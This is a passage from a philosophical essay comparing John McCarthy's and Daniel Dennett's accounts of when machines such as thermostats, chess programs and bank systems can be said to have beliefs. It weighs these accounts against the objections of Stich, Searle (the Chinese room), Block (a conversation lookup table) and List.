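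Dennett also imagined a contest between a Martian and a human. Both watch Mrs Gardner take a phone call from her husband, who tells her he is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour. She asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian has to calculate much more to make the same prediction, including how the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away to avoid a collision. If he knew nothing of beliefs and desires, the human's success would look like magic to him. Dennett noted that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who competes against a human is already treating that human as someone with beliefs and goals.

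The stockbroker example also suggests a better reason for excluding the lectern than the one Dennett gave. Many different physical events count as ordering shares, and what happens next depends on what they have in common. The lectern's supposed beliefs don't connect different events in this way, because the lectern does nothing. On this reading, asking whether the observer already knew what would happen is only a rough test for such a pattern.

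Dennett could call himself a realist about belief because, although nobody has to take the intentional stance, whether it would succeed is an objective fact. He could also call himself an interpretationist, since people can confirm that something has a belief only by taking the stance and seeing how well the predictions turn out. He rejected the more radical view that something could be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. He also denied that every question about belief has an answer. When someone deceives himself or seems to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what he believes, just as there may be no correct wiring diagram for a partly melted amplifier.

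An interpreter who takes the intentional stance makes no assumption about how beliefs are stored. Stephen Stich (2011) discusses an example with two robots in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*. Ruth has internal processes modelled closely on those of a woman called Mary, while Sally produces the same actions with a quite different program. Sally's delays and errors may differ from Mary's, but Dennett thought that Mary's beliefs and desires would predict Sally's actions just as well as they predict Ruth's.

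### A thermostat with beliefs about heat

If success in prediction is all that matters, a thermostat can have beliefs. Dennett thought these differ from a person's only in degree, but that the difference is enormous. We might at first grant a simple thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Attached to other equipment, the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. We can therefore say only that it believes something is too F or too G, where F and G could stand for cold and hot, or for slow and fast.

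Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat by giving it an eye that can recognize people huddling and shivering, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold the room is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. This device can no longer control a train, because its eye would be looking for shivering people and its knowledge of fuel prices and winters would be useless.

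Each addition rules out some possible meanings of F and G. Dennett wrote that eventually we can't imagine the device working anywhere else, and we say that it has beliefs about heat and about this very room. The device's structure never settles the interpretation in principle, but it does for practical purposes. In a note to the paper, he credited McCarthy with making a similar point in his comparison with cryptograms.

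Improving the thermostat doesn't by itself determine which boiler its beliefs are about, because it would work equally well with an identical boiler in an identical house. Dennett held that its beliefs are about the boiler it is connected to, and he said the same of a person's beliefs about the boiler in his own cellar. He saw no point between the simplest thermostat and a human being at which real representation of the world suddenly begins.

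### Wrong change at a lemonade stand

In an essay first published in 1981, the philosopher Stich objected to the assumption of rationality. A perfectly rational agent doesn't make mistakes in reasoning, so if beliefs are what such an agent would have, we can't use beliefs to predict or even describe those mistakes. Stich gave the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who hands him two cents too little in change. Under the order of revision that Dennett described in 1971, we should first suspect that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he wants to cheat. Stich would first assume that the boy isn't yet very good at doing sums in his head.

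Stich argued that people need such explanations in order to excuse and blame one another. He imagined Oscar, a safety engineer who failed to stop an operation that led to an explosion. Oscar's data logically implied an equation that any competent engineer would recognize as a warning, but nobody could have known that the data implied it until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. An ideally rational agent would have believed the equation. We excuse Oscar because people don't believe everything that follows from what they know. Stich also imagined Otto, whose job is to order an evacuation when a red light flashes. Otto remembers the instruction and sees the light, but says it never occurred to him to give the order. We reject this excuse and look for a hidden motive, because we can't imagine making that mistake ourselves.

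Research on reasoning also depends on describing mistakes. Stich noted in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* that a growing group of experimental psychologists had spent about a decade testing how people reason, and that much of what they found conflicted with Aristotle's view of people as rational. Their hypotheses would make no sense if nobody could coherently ascribe faulty reasoning to a believer.

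Dennett expected creatures to be rational because, he argued, natural selection favours those that mostly believe truths and act on them sensibly. Stich replied that selection favours useful beliefs, which may be false. If an animal with plenty to eat falls ill after one meal, it may do well to treat every similar food as poisonous, even if most of it is harmless. An invalid way of reasoning can also give the right answer in the situations an animal usually meets.

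Dennett (1981) replied in *Making Sense of Ourselves*. In earlier work that Stich quotes, he had accepted that people predict lapses, as when a spectator says that a chess player will forget about a knight once his opponent moves the queen. But he regarded such predictions as loose generalizations about human weakness, which would become design-stance or physical-stance predictions if anyone supported them rigorously. He also accepted that people use experience to correct the beliefs they ascribe, but insisted that this knowledge is "laid over a fundamental generative and normative framework".

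In 1971, Dennett defended the framework by comparing it with the rules of chess. If a population of poor players made an average of three illegal moves per game without noticing, we would say that they were playing chess badly, not that they were playing a different game whose rules allowed three such moves. Similarly, he thought a theory of belief shouldn't permit a set amount of bad reasoning.

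Dennett's method still works despite the objection if we can add facts about how particular agents go wrong, as the lemonade stand shows. Suppose that a glass costs 10 cents, the customer pays with a quarter, and the boy gives him 13 cents in change instead of 15. Most of what the boy does makes sense if he is rational. He believes that a quarter is worth 25 cents and that he owes the customer the difference, and he wants to pay it. Only the subtraction needs another explanation, which comes from what we know about children and arithmetic. Even there, we need the rational framework to tell which sum he was attempting and so to identify his answer as a mistake.

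Dennett's theory of what belief is needs more repair. The boy starts from true beliefs about the coin and the price, but he wrongly infers that 13 cents is the right change, a step no ideally rational agent would take. The interpretation that best predicts the boy's behaviour is therefore one in which he reasons imperfectly, and Dennett's definition of belief has to allow for such interpretations. In 1971 Dennett said that there is "no coherent Intentional description" of someone whose avowed beliefs contradict one another or the evidence. This is too strong if it covers ordinary errors. As Stich said, there is nothing incoherent about a man who has miscalculated his bank balance.

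Stich proposed that we measure believers against ourselves instead of against an ideal. On his view, saying that someone believes it is raining means that he is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say "It is raining" sincerely. This explains why we can easily describe the boy's mistake, which we might make ourselves, but struggle to make sense of Otto's. It is less helpful for machines whose mistakes are unlike ours. A chess program that never considers its opponent's reply may play thousands of games without overlooking a free piece, yet take a guarded knight every time. Its opponent can predict this by assuming that it plays rationally apart from that one limitation, but he has to learn about it by studying the program or watching it play.

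## Where do McCarthy and Dennett disagree?

In 1979, McCarthy called Dennett's reasons for ascribing mental qualities to machines very similar to his own, and said he was adding criteria for ascribing particular qualities to particular machines. Most of his other remarks about Dennett are in drafts he didn't publish. These include his comments on "True Believers" (1979), his review of three of Dennett's books (1989), and his 1990 notes on the design stance and on *The Intentional Stance*. Many remarks are only a line or two beside a page number, so they show his reactions as he read rather than a finished position.

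In earlier notes, McCarthy (1977) wrote that almost everything Dennett said seemed true but wasn't in a form that AI could use. AI needed to define belief and intentional action in formal logic, and to start with programs that deal with people in limited ways and extend them gradually, without first settling what belief or intention fundamentally is. For instance, a trip planner has to reason about what travel agents know, what they will do for a customer and what mistakes they might make, but it needs less knowledge than a program that looks after children. Most of McCarthy's disagreements with Dennett come from this difference in purpose.

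### What a chess program believes

McCarthy thought that the chess programs Dennett discussed had more limited minds than Dennett seemed to ascribe to them. Their beliefs were almost always about particular positions, and they believed almost no general propositions about chess. He thought this explained many of their weaknesses.

The chess programs McCarthy discussed couldn't even hold some beliefs about a single position. His example was the belief that Black has a backward pawn, which its neighbours have left behind and can't protect, and that White may be able to cramp Black's position by putting pressure on the pawn. To believe this, a program would need rules for deriving the statement in the right positions, and it would have to use the statement to choose which moves to examine. A program without the belief might still find a good move against the pawn, but only by trying out moves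 and scoring the results.

In *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, McCarthy (2006) made a similar complaint about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's language couldn't express the fact that it was a chess program that considered many more irrelevant moves than a person does, so it couldn't draw conclusions from that fact. Its victory shows that a program can play extremely well without general beliefs, which weakens McCarthy's explanation of why earlier programs played badly. But it doesn't show that he was wrong about what such programs believe.

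McCarthy also distinguished using a law of logic from believing it. Modus ponens, for example, lets us infer q from p and "if p then q". To use the rule, a program only has to add q to its memory when it finds the other two sentences there. To believe the rule, McCarthy thought, the program needs a language for stating facts about sentences, and a principle that connects those facts with the sentences themselves. Many programs of the time used modus ponens but couldn't reason about their own ability to use new facts.

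Suppose a trip planner has the rule "If the ten o'clock flight is full, take the train", but doesn't know whether the flight is full. If it can only use modus ponens, it does nothing with the rule until someone tells it that the flight is full. If it can also reason about its own inferences, it can work out that knowing whether the flight is full might be enough to decide how to travel, and ask the airline.

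A machine can't rely only on beliefs about rules, however. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts two premises but won't draw the conclusion until Achilles adds a third premise, that the conclusion follows from the first two. The tortoise then wants a fourth premise about the third, and so on forever. In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, McCarthy (1985) thought Achilles should have said at the start that he uses modus ponens because he is built that way, whatever its justification. In *Comments on Brainstorms*, McCarthy (1981) had already noted that some of a machine's information must be in its active hardware and not in written rules. But a tiny theoretical computer with four symbols and seven internal states would be enough hardware to avoid Carroll's regress, and it could read everything else from a tape.

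Dennett could accept all of this. In 1971, he wanted to predict which way a mouse would run from a cat, and the prediction was the same whether he ascribed a belief or a habit of inference to the mouse. Someone building the mouse, however, has to choose between the two.

### The queen that comes out early

An example in Dennett's essay collection *Brainstorms* (1978) can be used to test how far he and McCarthy disagree. The designer of a chess program remarked that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet the rival program contained no statement to that effect. Dennett used the example against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are sentences in an inner language.

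McCarthy agreed with Dennett that a machine need not store its beliefs as sentences, so he couldn't reject an ascription of belief on the grounds that the machine stored no such sentence. He ascribed to a thermostat the goal that the room should be OK, though this goal isn't written anywhere in the thermostat.

Whether the program meets his other criteria depends on how it works. Suppose it scores a position by counting the pieces on each side, then adds a little for every square its own pieces can move to. When both sides have moved their king's pawn forward two squares, White's queen can reach 4 squares from its starting square, but could reach 14 from g4. No other piece would gain as many squares by moving, so the program, playing White, moves the queen to g4. Black then attacks the queen with a knight, and White loses time by having to move it again.

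One belief predicate for this program ascribes only beliefs about particular positions, such as the belief that the best move here is queen to g4. Another adds the general belief that it should get its queen out early. The first is more economical, which McCarthy prefers, and already accounts for every move the program makes. The general belief doesn't change in a reasonable way, because the program didn't get it from a message, an observation or an inference, and wouldn't give it up after losing a hundred games. Since at least one reasonably good predicate leaves the general belief out, McCarthy's rule implies that this program doesn't believe it should get its queen out early.

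This verdict isn't much help to an opponent who doesn't know how the program scores positions, because he can't work out what it will believe about future positions. From the designer's remark, though, he can tell that he should prepare to chase the queen. McCarthy accepted similar ascriptions in his notes on *Brainstorms*, where he wrote that we could predict a program's behaviour if someone told us that it valued rooks no more highly than knights, or that it liked or disliked queen sacrifices. So he could have said that this program likes to have its queen out, and denied only that it has an opinion about how to play chess.

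We would also learn more from the designer's remark if it were about a person. Someone who thinks she should get her queen out early can usually say so, and may change her mind after losing enough games. By McCarthy's definitions, ascribing this belief to the program is therefore useful but only partly legitimate. It would be fully legitimate for a program that derived a rule about queens from its games, used the rule to choose moves and dropped it after bad results. Dennett could also distinguish the two programs, but only by how they behave.

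### How much of a mind to ascribe at once

In Dennett's intentional stance, an interpreter ascribes beliefs and desires together. In his comments on "True Believers", McCarthy wasn't convinced that ascribing beliefs always requires ascribing goals, and guessed that it is reasonable to ascribe much less complete sets of mental qualities. In a possible example from his 1979 paper, a program that plans trips has to use the information in books, and McCarthy suggested that the program might ascribe to the books "a passive form of knowledge". On this view, it could ascribe knowledge of when a train leaves to a printed timetable without ascribing any desires to it.

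The timetable is an awkward example for McCarthy, because it does no more than a stone does, and his preference for economy would leave it without beliefs. An electronic thermometer is a better example. If someone has left it in the sun, saying "It thinks the room is at 35°C" explains the number on its display and suggests moving it into the shade. Dennett could reply that we are tacitly ascribing the goal of displaying the right temperature, since no belief leads to an action by itself. We could add that goal, but anyone who knows what thermometers do doesn't need it to explain the display.

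McCarthy suspected that Dennett asked for too much because Dennett had to convince behaviourists that the intentional stance was worthwhile. He compared this to starting the number system at 2 to convince sceptics that numbers are useful. Nobody needs arithmetic to deal with a single object, so larger numbers make a better case for it. But without the number 1, we couldn't say what is left when we take 2 from 3. McCarthy placed the thermostat at 1 or perhaps 2, and in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* he placed a stone at zero.

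Dennett too granted beliefs to a simple thermostat, so this complaint is unfair if it means that he recognized only complex minds. But he and McCarthy ascribed different things to the thermostat. According to *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, someone who takes Dennett's stance says that the thermostat closed its switch because it perceived that the temperature was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be 65, and had a belief about closing the switch. McCarthy's simplest thermostat has one belief about the room and one goal, but no belief about what its signals do. Dennett's version fits McCarthy's own criteria better, because they require a machine to do what it believes will achieve its goals, and a thermostat with no beliefs about how to warm a room can't strictly do that.

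McCarthy also saw no need to assume that a chess program is perfectly rational. He allowed that this might be the right assumption for someone who knows nothing about the program, but he would have bet that a program chosen at random would fail to attack a strong defensive position and would waste time while its opponent prepared an attack. Likewise, he generally expected people to be "somewhat muddled", and was pleased and surprised when one turned out to be really rational.

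McCarthy did not think that a believer's beliefs must be mostly true. He imagined a paranoid man whose substantive beliefs are almost all false, and who lies about them to stay out of the asylum. This example does little to weaken Dennett's rule that false beliefs depend on many true ones, because to lie successfully the man has to know where he is, who the doctors are and what they want to hear.

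### Predicting mistakes and breakdowns

Dennett said that we need the physical stance to predict what a broken machine will do. McCarthy pointed out that this isn't true of all malfunctions. We can notice that an alarm clock is running slow and predict when it will ring, without knowing whether it has gears or transistors. If it loses six minutes an hour and we set it at 10 p.m. to ring at 7 a.m., it will ring at 8 a.m.

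McCarthy thought we can often predict people's malfunctions in a similar way, from their false beliefs or their stubborn pursuit of subgoals that conflict with their main goals. For example, a man who wants to save money may drive across town every week for cheaper petrol and spend more on the trip than he saves. We can predict next week's trip without assuming he is rational or knowing anything about his brain. In his notes on *Brainstorms*, McCarthy cited Freud's psychology as a theory that explains people by their mental states but doesn't assume they are fully rational.

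Dennett left some room for such cases by letting the interpreter of a very irrational person fall back on the design stance. The slow clock also fits his account fairly well, since we assume that everything except its speed works as its makers intended. McCarthy and Dennett still disagreed about whether a lapse of rationality takes us outside the intentional stance. McCarthy thought it usually doesn't, because most lapses are best described as mistaken beliefs. That description fits many errors, but not the one made by Stich's boy at the lemonade stand, who starts from true beliefs and subtracts wrongly.

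### The design stance and the designer stance

In his comments on "True Believers", McCarthy suggested that the intentional stance might be an example of the design stance. When we say that the stomach digests food, we take the design stance and treat evolution as the designer. McCarthy thought that intentional systems also "have to be that way", because otherwise they couldn't achieve their goals with the information and computing ability they have.

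McCarthy later made a more general claim in the 2006 draft, writing that any agent with limited knowledge and computing ability, whether human, Martian or machine, needs certain methods to achieve its goals. He gave the example that playing games like chess well requires something like alpha-beta pruning, a way of skipping lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. The example holds only if "something like" is read loosely, because DeepMind's program AlphaZero (2017) beat a leading alpha-beta program with a different search method, though it also looked ahead selectively.

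Lightning is a problem for the suggestion that the intentional stance is a kind of design stance. Dennett observed that we can predict lightning by treating it as looking for the best way to the ground, yet neither design nor natural selection produced it. McCarthy would probably have called this interpretation trivial. He wrote in a 1986 draft letter that objects produced by neither process almost never have a non-trivial interpretation in terms of beliefs and goals.

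The 2006 draft distinguishes Dennett's design stance from McCarthy's designer stance. Taking the design stance means looking at an existing artifact or organism in terms of what it is designed, or has evolved, to do. Taking the designer stance means considering how to design an artifact, which may involve giving it knowledge, beliefs and the ability to plan. In the case of McCarthy's overheated house, we take the design stance when we expect the heating to go off once the room is warm enough, and the designer stance when we ask what the system would have to know to notice a stuck valve and report it.

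McCarthy did not always use these terms consistently. In 1990, he said he wanted to carry Dennett's design stance further, which included imagining that we are designing language ourselves. In 1996, he admitted that he had been using "design stance" for what he now called the functional stance, which means considering what an object does without regard to its physics or composition. The philosopher Aaron Sloman had pointed out the mistake. McCarthy then defined the design stance as understanding a system in terms of its parts, which isn't what Dennett meant either.

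The designer stance changes the question raised by Dennett's story about Tom and the pizza parlors. Tom's friends secretly move him from one branch to another, and Dennett asks which men's room Tom's belief is about. McCarthy (1990), in notes on Dennett's *The Intentional Stance*, observed that Tom reorients himself promptly when told about the move and seems to need only that one fact. He therefore wanted to design a language for Tom's beliefs in which Tom would have to revise as few sentences as possible. An engineer could compare two such languages by counting the revisions, without deciding what Tom's belief was about.

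In the same notes, McCarthy complains that Dennett makes too little use of the design stance and doesn't discuss how to build a system in which propositions play a causal role. In the draft review, he called Dennett one of the philosophers closest to AI researchers in attitude, but regretted that Dennett was never as concrete as the definition of "can" for connected automata. This is a reasonable complaint from someone who wants to build a robot, but it isn't an objection to Dennett's account of what belief is, which could be correct even if it didn't help engineers.

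### Prediction and structure

McCarthy also objected to Dennett's view that believing something just means that the most predictive interpretation of the believer includes that belief. He replied that we usually want more than predictions. For example, we want to be able to say that nothing we tell a man will convince him that 2 + 2 = 5, a claim that covers countless conversations that will never take place. Someone could also predict the paths of the planets as accurately as they liked without knowing that energy and momentum are conserved. Dennett would have agreed with much of this, since the Martians in his thought experiment predict everything a stockbroker does and still miss a real pattern.

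They differed more over where to begin. In a passage that McCarthy copied into his notes, Dennett says that we first discover that the intentional stance works for an object, and then try to interpret some of its internal states as representations. In his view, a state is a representation because of its role in regulating the behaviour of such an object. McCarthy began by defining beliefs in terms of a machine's states. In his comments on "True Believers", he wanted more analysis of how beliefs are represented physically, and of why we can often ignore the details. He added that most of this analysis would be compatible with the ancient Greek belief that people think with their livers.

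The thermostat with cut wires shows why it matters whether we start from a machine's state or its behaviour. McCarthy could say that it still knows the room is too cold, because it is in the same state as a working thermostat in a cold room. Dennett's interpreter has no behaviour to predict, so would have to consider what the thermostat would do if someone reconnected it.

Dennett is not known to have published a reply to these criticisms, and he may never have seen most of them. In the 1986 letter, McCarthy supposed that Dennett had forgotten the 1979 paper, or had seen only a garbled version that Stanford issued because a secretary printed the wrong file. He also treated Dennett as an ally against Searle. In an essay in the journal *Daedalus*, Dennett wrote that philosophers had generally not been enthusiastic about the new style of philosophy introduced by AI.

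| | McCarthy | Dennett |
|---|---|---|
| What he wanted to explain | Which beliefs and other mental qualities a machine needs to act intelligently, and how people can describe what they know about it | How people predict and understand one another, animals and machines, and what it is to have a belief |
| What justifies an ascription | Every reasonably good belief predicate for the machine includes the belief | The most predictive interpretation of the system includes the belief |
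| What role structure plays | Beliefs belong to the machine's states, and its behaviour is evidence for them | Any structure will do if the predictions succeed; internal states count as representations because of their role in regulating behaviour |
| How small a mind may be | A thermostat with three possible beliefs and one goal; other systems may have beliefs without goals | A thermostat with about half a dozen beliefs, which the interpreter ascribes together with desires and rationality |

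## Does successful prediction show that a machine really has beliefs?

McCarthy and Dennett both ascribed a few beliefs to a thermostat. Many philosophers accept that such ascriptions can be useful but deny that they are literally true. They think successful prediction shows only that a machine behaves as if it had beliefs. The best-known arguments for this view come from the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block.

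### Searle on the thermostat

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, attacked what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. He quoted McCarthy's remark that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and asked his readers to take it seriously for a minute. His argument runs as follows:

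1. People have beliefs, while thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't. The study of the mind starts from facts like these.
2. If McCarthy's account of belief is correct, thermostats have beliefs.
3. Therefore McCarthy's account is false.

Searle acknowledged that he was asserting the starting facts without argument. But he argued that they matter because a science of the mind should explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers, and it can't do that if "the mind is everywhere".

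McCarthy replied to Searle's paper in the journal that published it. In his draft, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he denied that he ascribed beliefs to all machinery, including telephones and light switches. He thought it useful to ascribe beliefs to a system only when that is the best way to express what someone knows about it, as is sometimes the case with a thermostat. For example, we can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so it will turn off the furnace. The child already knows what fooling someone means, and can work out that the trick will stop working some time after the candle is gone.

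McCarthy's reply answers the complaint that the mind would be everywhere. Saying that a light switch believes someone wants light adds nothing to saying that the switch is on. But the reply doesn't show that a thermostat has beliefs in the same sense as a person. For Searle, a belief has content, is supposed to match the world, and can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or superstitious.

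The thermostat does better by this standard than Searle allowed. Its reading is supposed to match the room's temperature, so if the reading is wrong, a repairer corrects the thermometer. However, it can't believe anything weakly or dogmatically, because nothing in it corresponds to doubt or to weighing evidence. McCarthy could accept this, since he ascribed mental qualities one at a time. He and Searle disagreed about how many features of human belief something needs before we should say it has beliefs, and the answer matters little for a thermostat.

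### The Chinese room

Searle's other argument applies to every program, however elaborate. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written programs that answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, the programs can answer that he didn't, although this isn't stated in the story.

Searle imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and with English rules for matching Chinese symbols to one another by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, which are in fact stories and questions. By following the rules, he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. Applied to belief, the argument is:

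1. In the room, Searle does everything that a computer does when it runs the program.
2. He doesn't understand the stories, so he has no beliefs about the man or the hamburger.
3. Therefore running the program isn't enough to give a computer such beliefs.

Some of Searle's critics replied that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

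McCarthy thought the critics were right anyway. He called the man Mr. Hyde and the process the man carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy held that Jekyll does, provided it meets certain other conditions for understanding. He wrote in *Notes for Chinese Room symposium* (1990) that Searle confuses the mental qualities of one computational process with those of another that the first is interpreting. To interpret a program is to carry out its instructions one by one.

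Suppose a clerk carries out the bank's program by hand, using code numbers that mean nothing to her, so she has no idea how much money the customer has. The process she carries out refuses him £50 because his recorded balance is £40, but it would pay him if the record of his deposit had arrived. A listener learns as much about this process from "It thinks I have only £40" as he did about the bank's computer.

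Dennett made a similar point in an exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books. He asked which part of Searle could be said to enjoy a pizza. It would be a mistake to look for such a part, and he thought it equally mistaken to conclude that a whole system doesn't understand Chinese just because none of its parts does.

These replies show that the man's ignorance doesn't rule out beliefs in the process, but not that the process has any. Searle complained that his critics simply insisted that the system must understand. He added that if input, output and a program are enough for understanding, the stomach must understand something too, since we can describe digestion as information processing. McCarthy's comparison with cryptograms suggests an answer. Anyone who tried to read digestion as answers about hamburgers would have to invent a new code for every meal, whereas the room's answers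 make sense in ordinary Chinese.

### Original and derived intentionality

Searle had an explanation for why people say that an automatic door "knows" when to open. Tools are extensions of our purposes, so we find it natural to describe them metaphorically in mental terms. Philosophers say that such things have derived intentionality. For example, an encyclopedia is about thousands of things, but only because people wrote it and use it that way. Original intentionality would belong to a state that is about something in its own right. Searle's view then yields this argument:

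1. The states of an artifact are about something only because its designers and users treat them that way.
2. A belief is about something in its own right.
3. Therefore no artifact has beliefs, however well we predict its behaviour by ascribing them.

Dennett replied with two examples. One is an American vending machine that goes into a certain state when it accepts a quarter. We might say that it then believes it has received a quarter, and that a worthless metal disc of the right size and weight can fool it. Suppose someone moves the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 come from the same metal stock as American quarters, so the machine can't tell them apart. If its new owner wants it to collect quarter-balboas, accepting one is correct and accepting an American quarter is a mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett expected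 Searle to agree so far, and to conclude that the machine's states have no meaning of their own.

In the other example, you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you go into hibernation inside a robot that has to keep you alive until 2401. The robot must find energy, avoid danger and decide whether to cooperate with other robots, all without your help. It will form plans that you never thought of, and another robot might persuade it to abandon you. By Searle's reasoning, it has only derived intentionality, because you built it to protect you. But Dennett, following the biologist Richard Dawkins, argued that natural selection designed us as machines for preserving our genes, much as you designed the robot to preserve you. If that kind of origin makes intentionality derived, then human intentionality is derived too, and either people have no beliefs or beliefs can have derived intentionality.

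After reading Dennett's argument, McCarthy wrote to him in December 1986 that Dennett seemed to have "really fathomed" their difference with Searle. McCarthy's reservation about artifacts with two interpretations applies to the vending machine, which has two only because it responds identically to the two coins. An elaborate robot would rarely depend on such a coincidence.

Dennett recognized a weakness in his argument. Genes have no purposes and natural selection intends nothing, so it is odd to say that our thoughts derive their meaning from either. An opponent could say that natural selection gave people original intentionality, while a robot derives its intentionality from its engineer's. To answer this, Dennett must also claim that it makes no difference whether an engineer or natural selection produced the design. That is easier to believe of a robot that has made its own plans for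 four centuries than of a vending machine.

Some who accept the distinction don't think it rules out every machine. The philosopher Fred Dretske, who agreed with Searle about the computers of the time, thought an artifact might acquire original intentionality by learning, though it couldn't have any when first built. Searle said machines can think, since people are machines of a certain kind. He denied only that a program is enough for thought, and held that a thinking machine would need causal powers equal to those of a brain.

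### Block's table of conversations

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) discusses the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. If the doctrine is true, two systems could behave alike in all actual and possible circumstances and still differ in intelligence.

Block's example is a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to a certain length, all written in advance by its programmers. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. It can converse sensibly whatever anyone types, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. His example gives an argument about belief:

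1. We could predict the machine's remarks by ascribing beliefs to it, just as we can with a person.
2. It has no beliefs, because it only looks up lines that other people wrote.
3. Therefore predictability isn't enough for belief.

Nobody could build this machine, even for a short conversation. Suppose a customer types five questions of 50 letters, or about ten words, each. At Shannon's rate of about 1.5 bits per letter, there are about 2³⁷⁵, or 10¹¹³, sensible ways to write those 250 letters. The table needs at least a final reply for each, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If the customer can also type nonsense, the number rises to 26²⁵⁰, or about 10³⁵⁴.

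Dennett offered a definition of what it is to be a believer, so he can't dismiss the example just because of its size. By that definition, the machine would have beliefs if it existed and we could predict it reliably and abundantly from the intentional stance. He might accept this, since he already ascribed Mary's beliefs to the robot Sally even though Sally's program was quite different.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* defends a behavioural account in another way, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. For example, the machine can't tell a customer what time it is or whether his deposit has arrived, because the programmers fixed every answer in advance. Dennett could add that, as with his improved thermostat, connections with the world make beliefs about one thing rather than another, and this machine's only connection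 is a keyboard. But Block could give the machine a clock and access to the bank's records, which would only make the table larger.

Block's example therefore defeats Dennett's definition for anyone who is sure the machine would have no beliefs. It is a much weaker objection to ascribing beliefs to real machines. Such a table is far too large to build, so a real machine that answers new questions sensibly for an hour must be working out its answers in some more compact way. Its behaviour is therefore evidence about its internal processing, even if behaviour alone doesn't make something a believer.

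McCarthy is in a stronger position because he ascribed beliefs to a machine's internal states. In their preface to *Automata Studies* (1956), 25 years before Block's paper, he and Shannon described a machine that looks up all its responses, and suggested that a definition of thinking should take into account how a machine arrives at its responses. In his 1990 notes, McCarthy wanted to exclude "cheating" from the Chinese room. One cheat was a program like Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, which looks for certain words and rearranges the user's sentences. McCarthy didn't guarantee that he had thought of every cheat, but he considered it practically essential to distinguish a system's store of facts from its algorithms. Block's machine has no such store. If a customer mentions that he paid in £200, the machine only moves to a different place in the table and doesn't record the amount for later answers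 to use.

However, McCarthy's seven criteria for a good belief predicate don't require a store of facts. The state of Block's machine is its place in the table. Suppose we say the machine believes, in each state, what a sensible person would believe after the same conversation. These beliefs come from messages, change reasonably and agree with what the machine asserts, so the predicate seems good by McCarthy's criteria.

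McCarthy's preference for economy seems to offer a way to deny that Block's machine has beliefs about deposits. A rival predicate accounts for everything the machine does by ascribing only one belief at a time, about which line comes next in the table, and the goal of typing that line. If this predicate is reasonably good, the machine has no such beliefs under McCarthy's rule. But we could describe any computer this way, by saying that it believes only that a certain instruction comes next, so the rule would also deny beliefs about deposits to the bank's ordinary program. If McCarthy instead counted the length of the whole explanation, including the table, the rival predicate would be extremely uneconomical, and Block's machine would again count as having beliefs about deposits.

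To deny beliefs to Block's lookup table but still ascribe them to ordinary programs, McCarthy would need a further criterion, such as that many different responses depend on the same part of the machine's state. In the bank's program, a single balance affects payments, statements and overdraft warnings. Block's example shows that McCarthy's list of criteria is incomplete, but it doesn't defeat his approach.

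### The argument from indispensability

Searle agreed that we would ascribe mental states to a robot that behaved just like a person, as long as we knew nothing else about it. He thought we would stop once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. We ascribe mental states to dogs and apes, he wrote, because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because they are made of similar stuff to us. So he accepted that needing to ascribe mental states is part of the evidence for them, but he denied that we need to when we have the program.

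In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) asks whether AI systems have beliefs and desires, because he holds that free will requires acting on them. If ascribing beliefs and desires to a system explains it well, and especially if we can't explain it adequately without them, List takes this as good evidence that the system really has them. He compares this with physics, where the success of explanations that assume gravity is evidence that gravity exists. He thinks many AI systems meet this condition.

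Unlike Dennett, List treats successful explanation as evidence of agency, not as its definition. He compares it to his driving licence, which is evidence of his ability to drive but is not the ability itself. This protects his argument from the objection based on Block's machine. Just as a few people with licences can't drive, a machine might seem to have beliefs but have none.

List rejects the objection that a machine can't have beliefs because it runs a program. He replies that systems can be described at several levels, and that a correct description at a low level doesn't make a higher-level one false. Voting involves neurons and chemistry, for example, but we explain people's votes by what they believe and want. He also proposes that a mental state causes an action if the agent would not perform the action without that state, and would still perform it with that state in other similar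 circumstances.

The bank system's belief that the customer has only £40 passes this test as an explanation of why it refuses him £50. The system wouldn't refuse him without that belief, and with that belief it would refuse him even if his record were on another disk. The exact voltages in one memory chip fail the test, because the system could have stored the same balance with different voltages and still refused him. So the belief explains the refusal better than the voltages do.

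A critic can still deny that we need the word "belief". An engineer can explain the refusal by saying that the recorded balance was £40, which passes List's test just as well. We need some state that plays this role, but calling that state a belief is a further step.

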